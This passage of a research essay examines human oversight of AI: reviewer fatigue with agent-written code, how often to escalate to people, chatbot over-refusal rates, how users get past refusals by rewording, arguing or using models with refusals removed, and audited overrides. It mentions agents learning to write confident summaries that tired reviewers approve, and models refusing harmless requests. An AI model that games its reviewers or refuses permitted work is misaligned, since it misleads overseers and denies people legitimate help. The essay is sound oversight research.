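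Another check used people who had reviewed several agents. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). This suggests that the reviewers changed, unless all three agents improved at about the same pace, which is quite possible. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience also grows over time, so the two are hard to separate in a record of 17 reviews.

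*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed automated tests. The gap was about the same for more and less experienced reviewers, though the survey didn't follow anyone over time.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend they describe as the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result. In their sample of open-source projects, over half of agents' pull requests accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Both trends could be real, since a larger share of changes can get a review while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy.

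The finding also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person involved was the submitter, typically the developer who had started the agent. That developer counts as a reviewer if we treat the agent as the author, but otherwise is checking their own work.

A randomized experiment could settle the question about habituation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides the effect of an AI tool at a given time into the effect on someone new to it and the additional effect of having used it before. To measure the additional effect, a company could randomly assign half of its reviewers to handle agents' code for three months and the other half to handle only people's code. Both groups would then review the same agent-written changes, some with planted mistakes. Improvement in the agents couldn't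 explain a difference between the groups, because both would see the same code.

### More code than people can review

Reviewers may also approve more because they have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the company had about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but one and a half times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

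The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If people had been getting used to the code and losing interest, we might expect their commented reviews to become rarer. The result looks more like reviewers had a fixed amount of effort to give, as in the compliance budget theory, and approved the extra work without comment.

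Reviewers at this company don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month.

The company also handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a rough sign of mistakes, didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss security holes nobody had found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

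Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for pull requests with traceable AI use and by 54% for other pull requests. Over about the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. A 54% lower comment rate applied to 2.83 times as much code gives about 1.3 times as many comments, so reviewers may have written at least as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

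Some of the missing comments may now come from AI, since a person has no need to point out a bug that a bot has already reported. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 developers said they had used AI to help them review, and 93% had seen an AI bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing.

### How often should a person be asked?

If people can review only so much carefully, a system that asks them about everything may use up their attention on harmless requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person, which Turan calls escalation. The reviewer is reliable up to a capacity *C* and then declines:

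*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, and the load is the number of requests so far. If *C* is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. At the 50th, the load is 25 over capacity, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th request onward, *r* stays at 0.2.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions and counted 83 as dangerous because they needed approval or a block. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard or the reviewer missed them.

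| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula accounts for most of the 57%. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, a reviewer who saw all 125 actions would miss none of the dangerous ones in the first 25, an average of 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60, or 52% overall. The simulated figure is probably higher because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.

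Asking less often helps only if the guard can tell which actions are dangerous. Suppose the guard sent the reviewer the same 64% of actions, 80 out of 125, but picked them at random. The reviewer would be fresher on average, but 36% of the dangerous actions would run without review. By the same formula, 59% of the dangerous actions would get through, compared with 52% when the reviewer sees everything. Even a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer. A company should find out how well its guard identifies dangerous actions before it cuts the number of requests.

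Turan assumes the fatigue curve and leaves measuring it in people to future work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which gave Turan the idea of a tiring reviewer, also uses simulated reviewers. Its reviewers improve during a warm-up before they decline. Turan's curve doesn't allow for rest, so it describes one long sitting rather than months of work.

Real reviewers also make mistakes from the start. Early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. If that is typical of a fresh reviewer, asking less often can't do much by itself, and a clearer prompt might help more. With a capacity of 25, the model predicts that the participants in Yan's experiment, who made either 10 or 18 decisions in a session of about 15 minutes, would catch everything. They blocked only 54% to 60% of the actions that went too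 far.

The set of 125 actions is small, and Turan chose many of them because they were hard to judge. Reasonable people could also disagree about which were dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The cautious reviewer would therefore want to be asked about the other 80 and the pragmatic one about the other 38, so the best number of requests depends on the reviewer as well as the guard.

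### Keeping reviewers attentive

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect ways to keep people alert while they oversee agents, including breaks, rotation and planted mistakes. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with checks on anyone who approves many changes in a row. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on people who review agents' work, and Mitchell and colleagues call for others to evaluate them.

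Rotation can mean sharing the reviews among more people or having the same people alternate between tasks. In Turan's model, two reviewers who split 50 requests both stay within a capacity of 25, while one reviewer who handles them all is down to 50% by the end. But if the team already has too much to read, rotation doesn't reduce the total. A new reviewer may also know the code less well and miss mistakes that a regular reviewer would catch.

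Mitchell and colleagues cite aviation research that provides some evidence for alternating between tasks. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitoring an automated system missed many of its failures. After doing the system's job by hand for ten minutes, they caught more. Reviewers who regularly write code might benefit in the same way, and would also keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

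Planted mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, show whether a reviewer is still catching errors. Ordinary approvals can't show this because real dangers are too rare, but 20 canaries would give a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses mistakes. A manager could then offer the reviewer a break or training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that companies might use it to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the canaries rather than real mistakes.

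Checking for streaks of approvals works better for code reviews than for permission prompts. If each decision were independent, a reviewer who approves 42% of changes would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row, so a streak like that is worth investigating. Someone who approves 97% of permission prompts would have a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so a long streak of those approvals means little.

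Other measures slow people down or change their incentives. A company could require reviewers to write down their judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so a company that adds this step may soon face pressure to let reviewers skip it. They also suggest that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the work, and that companies should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

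Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a project at an AI company and, at short notice, question its team for perhaps 90 minutes. The team couldn't use AI to work out its answers. If it failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the project. If teams couldn't explain a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance.

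Nobody has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to make people more careful even before an auditor arrives. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to rotate, so that new people periodically examine each team's work.

Some governments and AI companies favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs frequent approval at first and gets more freedom as it proves reliable. People then concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Singapore's framework for AI agents, for example, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour and when the agent reaches a limit the user has set.

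Evidence of an agent's reliability has to come from how its work turned out, because an agent whose reviewer approves everything unread will have a perfect approval record. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

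## Chatbot refusals that users can get around

After a chatbot refuses, a user who still wants an answer has to reword the request, argue, explain the purpose or switch to another chatbot. There is no button to click past the refusal, as there is for code reviewers and for developers who approve an agent's commands.

Getting around a refusal takes more thought than clicking through a permission prompt, so habituation is less of a worry here. The bigger worry is that someone who gets an answer on the second try learns that the refusal wasn't final. By Laplace's rule of succession, a person who has argued with eight refusals and won every time should expect a 90% chance of winning the next argument.

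Arguing works on only some refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguishes three layers. A classifier can stop a request before the model finishes answering, the model can refuse, or a filter can remove the finished answer. Only the model's own refusals can change in response to what the user says. When Jordan sent 7,664 test requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so arguing could have helped with only about half of those requests.

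### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Jordan ran several public sets of these requests in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal only if two other AI models both classified it as one. The table shows what share of the requests in three of these sets each model itself refused.

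| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The table leaves out requests that a classifier blocked, which matters mainly for Opus 5. With those included, Opus 5 turned away 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard requests and 28.7% of FalseReject requests.

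These models have almost stopped making the mistakes that XSTest tests for. The other two sets consist of harmless requests designed to be hard for models to recognise as harmless, so the 45% refusal rate shouldn't be expected for ordinary questions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations with earlier models. Refusals, including justified ones, made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat.

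As with other safeguards, most refusals can be false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses about 500, so 84% of its refusals are false alarms, and a user who argues with one is usually right to do so.

Users can sometimes get around a refusal by sending the same request again. Jordan took the requests that each model had refused, except the clearly harmful ones, and sent each one to that model four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of these requests got a mixture of answers and refusals. The share rises to between a fifth and a third under a looser rule for replies on which the two judges disagreed. This inconsistency can mislead users, because someone who rewords a request and gets an answer will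 probably credit the new wording, when the old wording might also have worked the second time.

### What people do next

Refusals don't seem to cause many complaints. In the LMSYS and WildChat conversations, refusals were about as common among responses that drew negative feedback as among other responses. Users complained mostly about bad answers. They also tended to praise the model when it answered a request it should have refused, so some users notice when they have got past a safeguard. But these complaints don't include anyone who closed the window after a refusal without commenting.

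Other users keep trying after a refusal. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for programming conversations in WildChat in which a model refused to write code, then wrote it after a follow-up message. An AI model picked out the candidates and two researchers checked each one. The paper calls these cases "refusal circumvention" and avoids describing them as attacks. That caution is sensible because a student clearing up a misunderstanding and a criminal inventing an excuse can leave logs that look the same.

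Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had encountered refusals, and interviewed six. It also surveyed 21 mental health professionals and interviewed ten.

The six users responded differently. One was angry at first but came to think the chatbot had been right to recommend professional help. Another accepted that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched to Google's Gemini after questions about prayer and ritual triggered refusals in ChatGPT, and found Gemini somewhat less restrictive.

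One user had seen so many refusals that she could spot the standard phrases even inside a longer, friendly reply. She preferred blunt refusals because they made it clear that something she had written was "tripping the system". Repetition had made her more alert to refusals, the opposite of habituation. She had also learned something about what triggers them, which a person could use to avoid misunderstandings or to hide a dangerous intention.

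Several of the refusals that users described were plain mistakes. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He said afterwards that he no longer felt the chatbot was on his side and wondered what it would do with his information. These accounts come from six volunteers, which is too few to show how common such reactions are, but at least some people take a refusal personally.

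The wording of a refusal may encourage users to get around it, because a user with a harmless request can easily read an ethical reason as an accusation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested usually gave ethical reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time, while older models such as GPT-4o mostly refused without giving a reason.

### Full refusal or partial answer

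*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of a refusal matters. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies. Participants played someone with a harmless motive for half of their questions and a harmful motive for the other half. For instance, a question about classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted jokes to use against a group of people.

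The researchers had prepared five replies to each question: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer to help with a related topic, and a partial answer with general information but no usable details. In one group, the chatbot fully answered every question that had a harmless motive and withheld something whenever the motive was harmful. In the other group, it did the reverse.

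The table shows how each reply changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Offer of related help | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

The type of reply had a large effect on satisfaction. Full answers scored about 5.5, which puts partial answers at about 4.1 and flat refusals at about 2.1. The type of reply also explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the chatbot had been, while the motive they were role-playing explained 0.04%. People evidently liked getting an answer, even when they were playing someone who shouldn't have had one.

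In Zheng and colleagues' data, people with a harmless motive seem to mind refusals more than people with a harmful one, as one would expect, though they conclude the opposite. The chatbot withheld answers from harmless questions only in the group where it got every decision wrong, and their statistical model counts the effect of being in that group separately. When we add that effect back in, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for people with a harmless motive and 3.0 for people with a harmful one. Partial answers lowered it by about 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively.

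In the experiment, people were playing roles, the questions were mild, and nobody could reply to the chatbot, so we don't know whether a partial answer would have stopped them from trying again.

Partial answers in this experiment also hid that anything was missing, yet participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave an honest reason. People who don't realise that a chatbot has held something back won't look for a workaround, but they also won't correct a misunderstanding or ask a doctor instead. A chatbot can avoid this by giving the general information and saying what it has left out.

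Zheng and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 and found that they seldom gave partial answers. One likely reason is that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal.

### Repeated refusals

Giving a reason for a refusal helps less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each and the replies of an AI system that refused to answer none, two or four of them. When the system refused twice, adding a reason raised people's satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

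The refusals didn't change how much people trusted the system's other answers, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a few refusals will make people distrust the whole product. But the system refused because it supposedly lacked good information, not because the question was unsafe, and participants couldn't push back.

In sensitive conversations, a chatbot may repeat the same refusal while the user becomes more upset. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this refusal looping. In its example, a user argues that stealing from an insured shop hurts nobody. The chatbot twice gives the same one-sentence reply, that it can't encourage illegal behaviour, and ignores the new argument in the user's second message.

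Deng and colleagues tested five chatbots with simulated users. A language model played characters taken from 298 difficult dialogues. Each character talked to each chatbot twice, once with a script in which the character's anger built up and then gave way to weary detachment, and once without it. Another AI model then checked the conversations for breakdowns, including repeated refusals, shallow sympathy and contradictory advice. With the script, the share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama 3.

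The study shows that some chatbots handle an angry user badly. It can't show that refusals make people angry, because the script made the characters angry whatever the chatbot replied. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are also old models. Tang and colleagues' few interviews are better evidence of how real people feel.

### Does getting round one refusal change the next?

No published study seems to have followed the same users over several refusals to find out whether getting past one by arguing makes them more likely to argue again. *RAW* (2026) develops a way to estimate, from the LMSYS and WildChat logs, how a refusal affects whether a user continues the conversation. However, a user who continues may still accept the next refusal.

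An experiment could test whether refusals that users can get around teach them to ignore safety. Researchers would give regular chatbot users a month of ordinary tasks on a modified chatbot, with the same requests for everyone. One group would get refusals that the chatbot drops when the user explains or rewords the request. A second group would get the same refusals, but the chatbot would never drop them. A third would get answers straight away. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of getting past refusals from the effect of seeing them.

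At the end, everyone would get the same new refusals, some on unfamiliar topics and some from a different chatbot. The researchers would count how many people reworded, switched or gave up. To avoid giving out anything dangerous, they could use a harmless rule that participants had good reason to respect, such as keeping another person's private notes confidential. If 40% of the second group tried to get around the new refusals, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%.

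Before they began, the researchers would also have to check how long the chatbot keeps its position when users push back. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) offers a model for this. Its scripted user rejects the chatbot's advice to seek human help up to ten times, stopping once a reply no longer contains that advice.

If getting past a refusal does make people argue more with later ones, the harm depends on who they are. People who ask only harmless questions will rarely meet a justified refusal, so learning to argue mostly benefits them by getting them answers they were wrongly refused. People who want to cause harm already have a reason to look for a workaround, though practice might help them find one faster.

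Refusals that users can get around are more worrying when a user's situation changes. A novelist might learn that a chatbot will discuss overdoses if told the question is for a book. If the novelist becomes suicidal a year later and asks again, a refusal would protect them, but they already know which explanation gets around it.

Users could also learn to say less. One psychologist told Tang and colleagues that after she has to report a client's plan for suicide, the client sometimes resolves not to tell her anything again. A therapist can try to rebuild trust, but chatbot users who have learned which words lead to a crisis-line number can leave them out, giving the model less information if they are in crisis.

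### Why an imperfect refusal can still help

Refusals work fairly well on people who ask once and give up. Jordan also sent the six models three public sets of harmful requests, in plain wording. The models refused between 60% and 98% of the requests, depending on the model and the set. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but Anthropic's classifier stopped another 35% of the requests in that set, so only about 6% got past both the model and the classifier. Companies may have trained their models on these public sets, so less familiar requests could get through more often.

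A refusal also makes a persistent attacker work harder. Jordan cites research by Singhania and colleagues (2025), who tested models with multi-message attacks in several languages. In conversations that began with a refusal, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6%. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 15 conversations on average instead of two. The real difference is probably smaller, because models are more likely to refuse the most blatant requests at the start, and those would have been harder to get answered anyway.

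Meincke and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary persuasion on three models in 126,000 conversations, and the share of objectionable requests that succeeded rose from 35% to 51%. In studies from 2024 and 2025, the best attacks that build up over several messages succeeded 84% to 94% of the time. The model's refusals alone don't stop a skilled attacker, which is a good reason to add a separate classifier.

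One skilled person may spend days on a jailbreak that hundreds of others can copy from a forum in a minute. But AI companies can read public forums too, and train their next model to resist the jailbreaks they find. A copied jailbreak may therefore stop working, as Chrome's old bypass keywords did, and someone who only knows how to copy has to wait for a new one.

Most of the benefit of an imperfect refusal comes from stopping people who are curious, angry or careless and don't want the answer very much. If getting past it takes an hour, it stops everyone who wouldn't spend an hour trying. It does little to stop the few who would gladly spend a week, and they may be the most dangerous.

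### Models with refusals removed

A user can also avoid refusals altogether by running a model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. This is possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Research that Jordan cites helps explain why refusals are so easy to separate from the rest of a model. Refusing depends largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity, and a different pattern represents whether a request is harmful, so a model can lose the tendency to refuse and still recognise harmful requests.

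A model altered to remove its refusals is more like a coding agent's bypass flag than a jailbreak. Once one person has made the change, nobody who downloads the model has to reword their requests. The original maker can't withdraw the altered model or see how people use it.

A user whose request is wrongly refused has several good substitutes to try, and opening another website is much easier than finding and running an altered model. One user in Tang and colleagues' interviews who was tired of ChatGPT's refusals went to Gemini, a mainstream chatbot with refusals of its own. People in China, by contrast, turned to VPNs when they had no good substitute for Instagram. The gateway effect could still apply to some wrongly refused users, since a person who installs an altered model to write a violent novel can later ask it for anything.

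Download counts can't settle this, because they don't show why people wanted the model or what they asked it. Browsing records for chatbot users, like those Brown and colleagues used to study age checks, would be more informative. Researchers could use them to test whether people are more likely to visit a site offering altered models in the days after a refusal, and whether such visits become rarer when a company reduces its over-refusals.

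### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models that makes refusals less common. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and refuse it otherwise, and that their decisions depended too much on how a request was worded. They give two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other because it sounded more suspicious.

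With safe completions, the training judges the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many requests, and each reply earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The following example applies the formula to four replies to a borderline request, using made-up scores.

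| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer gets zero no matter how helpful it is. A flat refusal is completely safe but scores low, so training pushes the model toward the most helpful reply that is still safe.

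OpenAI also changed its rules on wrongdoing. The old rules required a model to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on committing a crime. The new ones forbid answers that would make a crime materially easier. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but may not give instructions. If the user says they intend to do harm, the model should still refuse.

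Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. The new training made answers safer when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose, and made little difference to safety when the purpose was plainly bad. The remaining mistakes were less severe, and the models were more helpful. The comparison of the two experimental models is the stronger evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. But OpenAI wrote the rules and used its own AI models for much of the grading.

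Outside tests since then have found worse results. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that can interpret images as well as text, and counted how often they gave a safe but useful answer where one was possible. The GPT-5 models did best, averaging only 7.9%. *DUAL-Bench* concludes that most models still either answer or refuse. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because requests with images may be harder than the text requests OpenAI used.

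Over-refusal hasn't gone away either. OpenAI used safe completions in its GPT-5 models, yet in Jordan's tests a year later GPT-5 mini refused 37% of the harmless requests in FalseReject. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused 26%, but it is also a more capable model, so better safety training may not be the reason for the improvement.

Another of Jordan's results suggests that models could use safe completions more often. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to produce something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of them, the model answered every time. The models would already give a general answer, but the user had to think to ask for one. A model that offered it unprompted would give many people what they needed without an argument that taught them how to get past refusals.

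A general answer helps only people who don't need specifics. A nurse who needs to know the exact dose of a painkiller that is dangerous for a particular patient gains little from a paragraph about overdoses, and still has to persuade the chatbot to give the dose. Better training can't fix that, because the right answer depends on who is asking, and the model has only the user's word about who they are unless the company verifies professionals in advance.

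## Designing the exit: audited overrides, verified access and blocks without override

Someone who pretends to be a nurse to get past a chatbot's refusal loses nothing by lying. Most overrides have the same weakness, because users usually face no consequences for carelessly clicking "continue". One remedy is to have someone check the user's answer afterwards.

### Overrides with consequences

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, tested versions of the email program Thunderbird that made users answer questions before opening an attachment that might contain a virus. If a user didn't remember the meeting that a message mentioned, for example, the program explained that attackers often invent meetings and kept the file closed. The audited version also warned users that it would forward their answers to auditors, who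 could suspend anyone whose answers were unjustified.

People opened significantly fewer suspicious files with the audited dialogs than with unaudited dialogs that asked the same questions. The audits had no significant effect on whether people opened the files they needed.

*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Participants played an office worker with ten unread messages, each with a Word file attached. They needed two of the files for their work, and the other eight were suspicious. They handled one set of messages in ordinary Thunderbird, then a similar set in the audited version. Opening a suspicious file locked them out of their email for three minutes the first time and six minutes the second. Each later mistake led to another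 six-minute lockout and a $1 deduction from their pay.

The thesis also tested two other versions. One asked the questions without the audits but, like the audited version, shuffled the answers and delayed the button that opened the file. The other rewarded safe choices with praise and prizes.

| Version | People | Suspicious files opened with ordinary Thunderbird | Suspicious files opened with the new version |
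|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with shuffled answers | 13 | 79% | 52% |
| Same questions, with audits and penalties | 7 | 66% | 27% |
| Praise and prizes | 12 | 82% | 20% |

Everyone in the audited group still opened both files they needed, so the penalties made people more selective rather than afraid of every attachment. Most of the improvement came after the second suspicious file, as we would expect if people were learning that a wrong answer could be penalized.

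Seven people is a very small group, though, and they always used ordinary Thunderbird first, so practice may have helped. The researchers also left out people who were already careful. Because eight of the ten files were suspicious, participants met their first penalty within minutes, which might take months in a real inbox.

Villamarín Salomón suggests that auditors send test messages with attachments that staff shouldn't open. The program can then detect a mistake and respond within seconds, and the auditors have less real email to read. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar test for people who review agents' work, using planted mistakes.

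Penalties give people a reason to pay attention, but they don't help someone who can't recognise the danger. Some participants trusted messages that seemed to come from a coworker and thought the penalty was unfair. The audited group rated their willingness to recommend the program to a friend at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 in the rewarded group.

The rewards also seemed to have a lasting effect. Seven of the 12 people in that group came back after several weeks and opened no suspicious files, even though the rewards had stopped. Those who returned may have been the most conscientious, however. Villamarín Salomón advises organizations to use punishment only as a last resort.

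Promising audits and not carrying them out could do more harm than having no audits. The thesis cites earlier research in which employees lost respect for security in general when threatened punishments never came. A modest penalty works only if checks are frequent. If a false answer saves 30 seconds and getting caught brings a six-minute suspension, auditors must catch more than one false answer in 12 for the expected penalty to outweigh the time saved.

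### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals call their emergency override for patient records "break the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm. A doctor who isn't assigned to the patient gets a warning and often has to give a reason before opening the record. The system logs the access for later review.

An audited override can easily become routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff used the override too often for it to be an exception. The log was also too large to search effectively for misuse.

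Staff may break the glass often because the access rules don't fit their work, so frequent use doesn't prove that they were snooping. Patients move between wards and doctors cover for one another, so a list of who treats whom is soon out of date. Factory workers face a similar problem when they can't set up a machine with its guard closed.

In that case, the hospital should fix the rules before it asks staff to be more careful. Suppose staff override the access block ("break the glass") 10,000 times a week and a privacy officer can check 50 cases, so each case has a 0.5% chance of being checked. If the hospital gives on-call doctors automatic access to the records of their ward's patients and this removes 95% of the cases, 500 remain and the chance rises to 10%. But the broader rule could also let more people look at records they don't need, without a warning.

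### Asking for a reason

Many systems ask people for a reason before they override a safeguard. This could make them stop and think, and it gives an auditor something to check. But people in a hurry can choose the first reason on the list or type a single letter, and they soon do this as automatically as they click "OK".

The Thunderbird experiment suggests how often people supply a false reason. Participants could open an attachment only by claiming they had reason to expect it. In the version without audits, they opened 52% of the suspicious attachments this way, even though the shuffled answers made it harder to click from memory. Some of them were probably fooled rather than dishonest, but requiring a reason is still little use as a safeguard on its own.

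Audits reduced the figure to 27% in the other group, which suggests that people answer more truthfully when someone might check. Questions are also more useful when the answer changes what happens next. Thunderbird's questions were about facts the computer couldn't determine, such as whether the user remembered a meeting, and some answers led to specific advice. If every reason on a list opens the file, people gain nothing by answering honestly.

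A hospital could use the reasons doctors give for overrides to find faulty alerts. If doctors keep overriding an alert because the patient already takes the drug safely, the hospital can stop showing it for such patients. Someone should check the reasons first, though, because Nanji and colleagues found that only about half of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate.

### Matching a number

With login approvals, the problem is that people approve requests they didn't make. Many companies protect accounts by sending a notification to the employee's phone after someone enters the password. In early versions, the employee usually just tapped "approve", so an attacker who had stolen the password could send request after request until the employee tapped it by mistake or to make the notifications stop. An attacker got into Uber's systems this way in 2022, when a contractor eventually accepted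 a request.

Microsoft reported that year that about 1% of users approved a simple request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 300 employees would have about a 95% chance that at least one of them approved the first request (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

With number matching, the login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into their phone. Microsoft made this compulsory for notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023. If an attacker is logging in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the employee can't see it. Guessing a two-digit number would work about once in 100 attempts.

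Number matching should therefore stop nearly all reflexive approvals, but it is unclear how many mistaken approvals remain, because Microsoft's 1% figure is from before the change. Attackers can also adapt by phoning an employee, pretending to be the IT department and reading out the number, or by building a fake login page that displays it. In both cases the employee is paying attention but is wrong about who is asking.

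The design works because the employee needs to know whether they started this login, and the number tests that. Typing a number would help much less with a coding agent's permission prompts, because the developer did start the session and the number would be on the screen for dangerous and harmless commands alike. It would slow the developer down, as the swipe and typing designs do, without showing which commands are safe.

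### Verified access to cybersecurity models

AI companies have begun to check who a user is before relaxing a model's refusals. Security professionals need fewer refusals because their work often looks like an attack. To find out whether a company's website is vulnerable, for example, they may have to break into it with the company's permission. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

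Verification can help reduce false alarms. In the earlier chatbot example, 84% of refusals were mistakes because only 1 request in 1,000 was harmful. If vetting users reduced the harmful share to 1 in 100,000 and the chatbot kept the same refusal rule, about 99.8% of refusals would be mistakes. The company would then have good reason to refuse less, unless a single harmful answer could do enormous damage.

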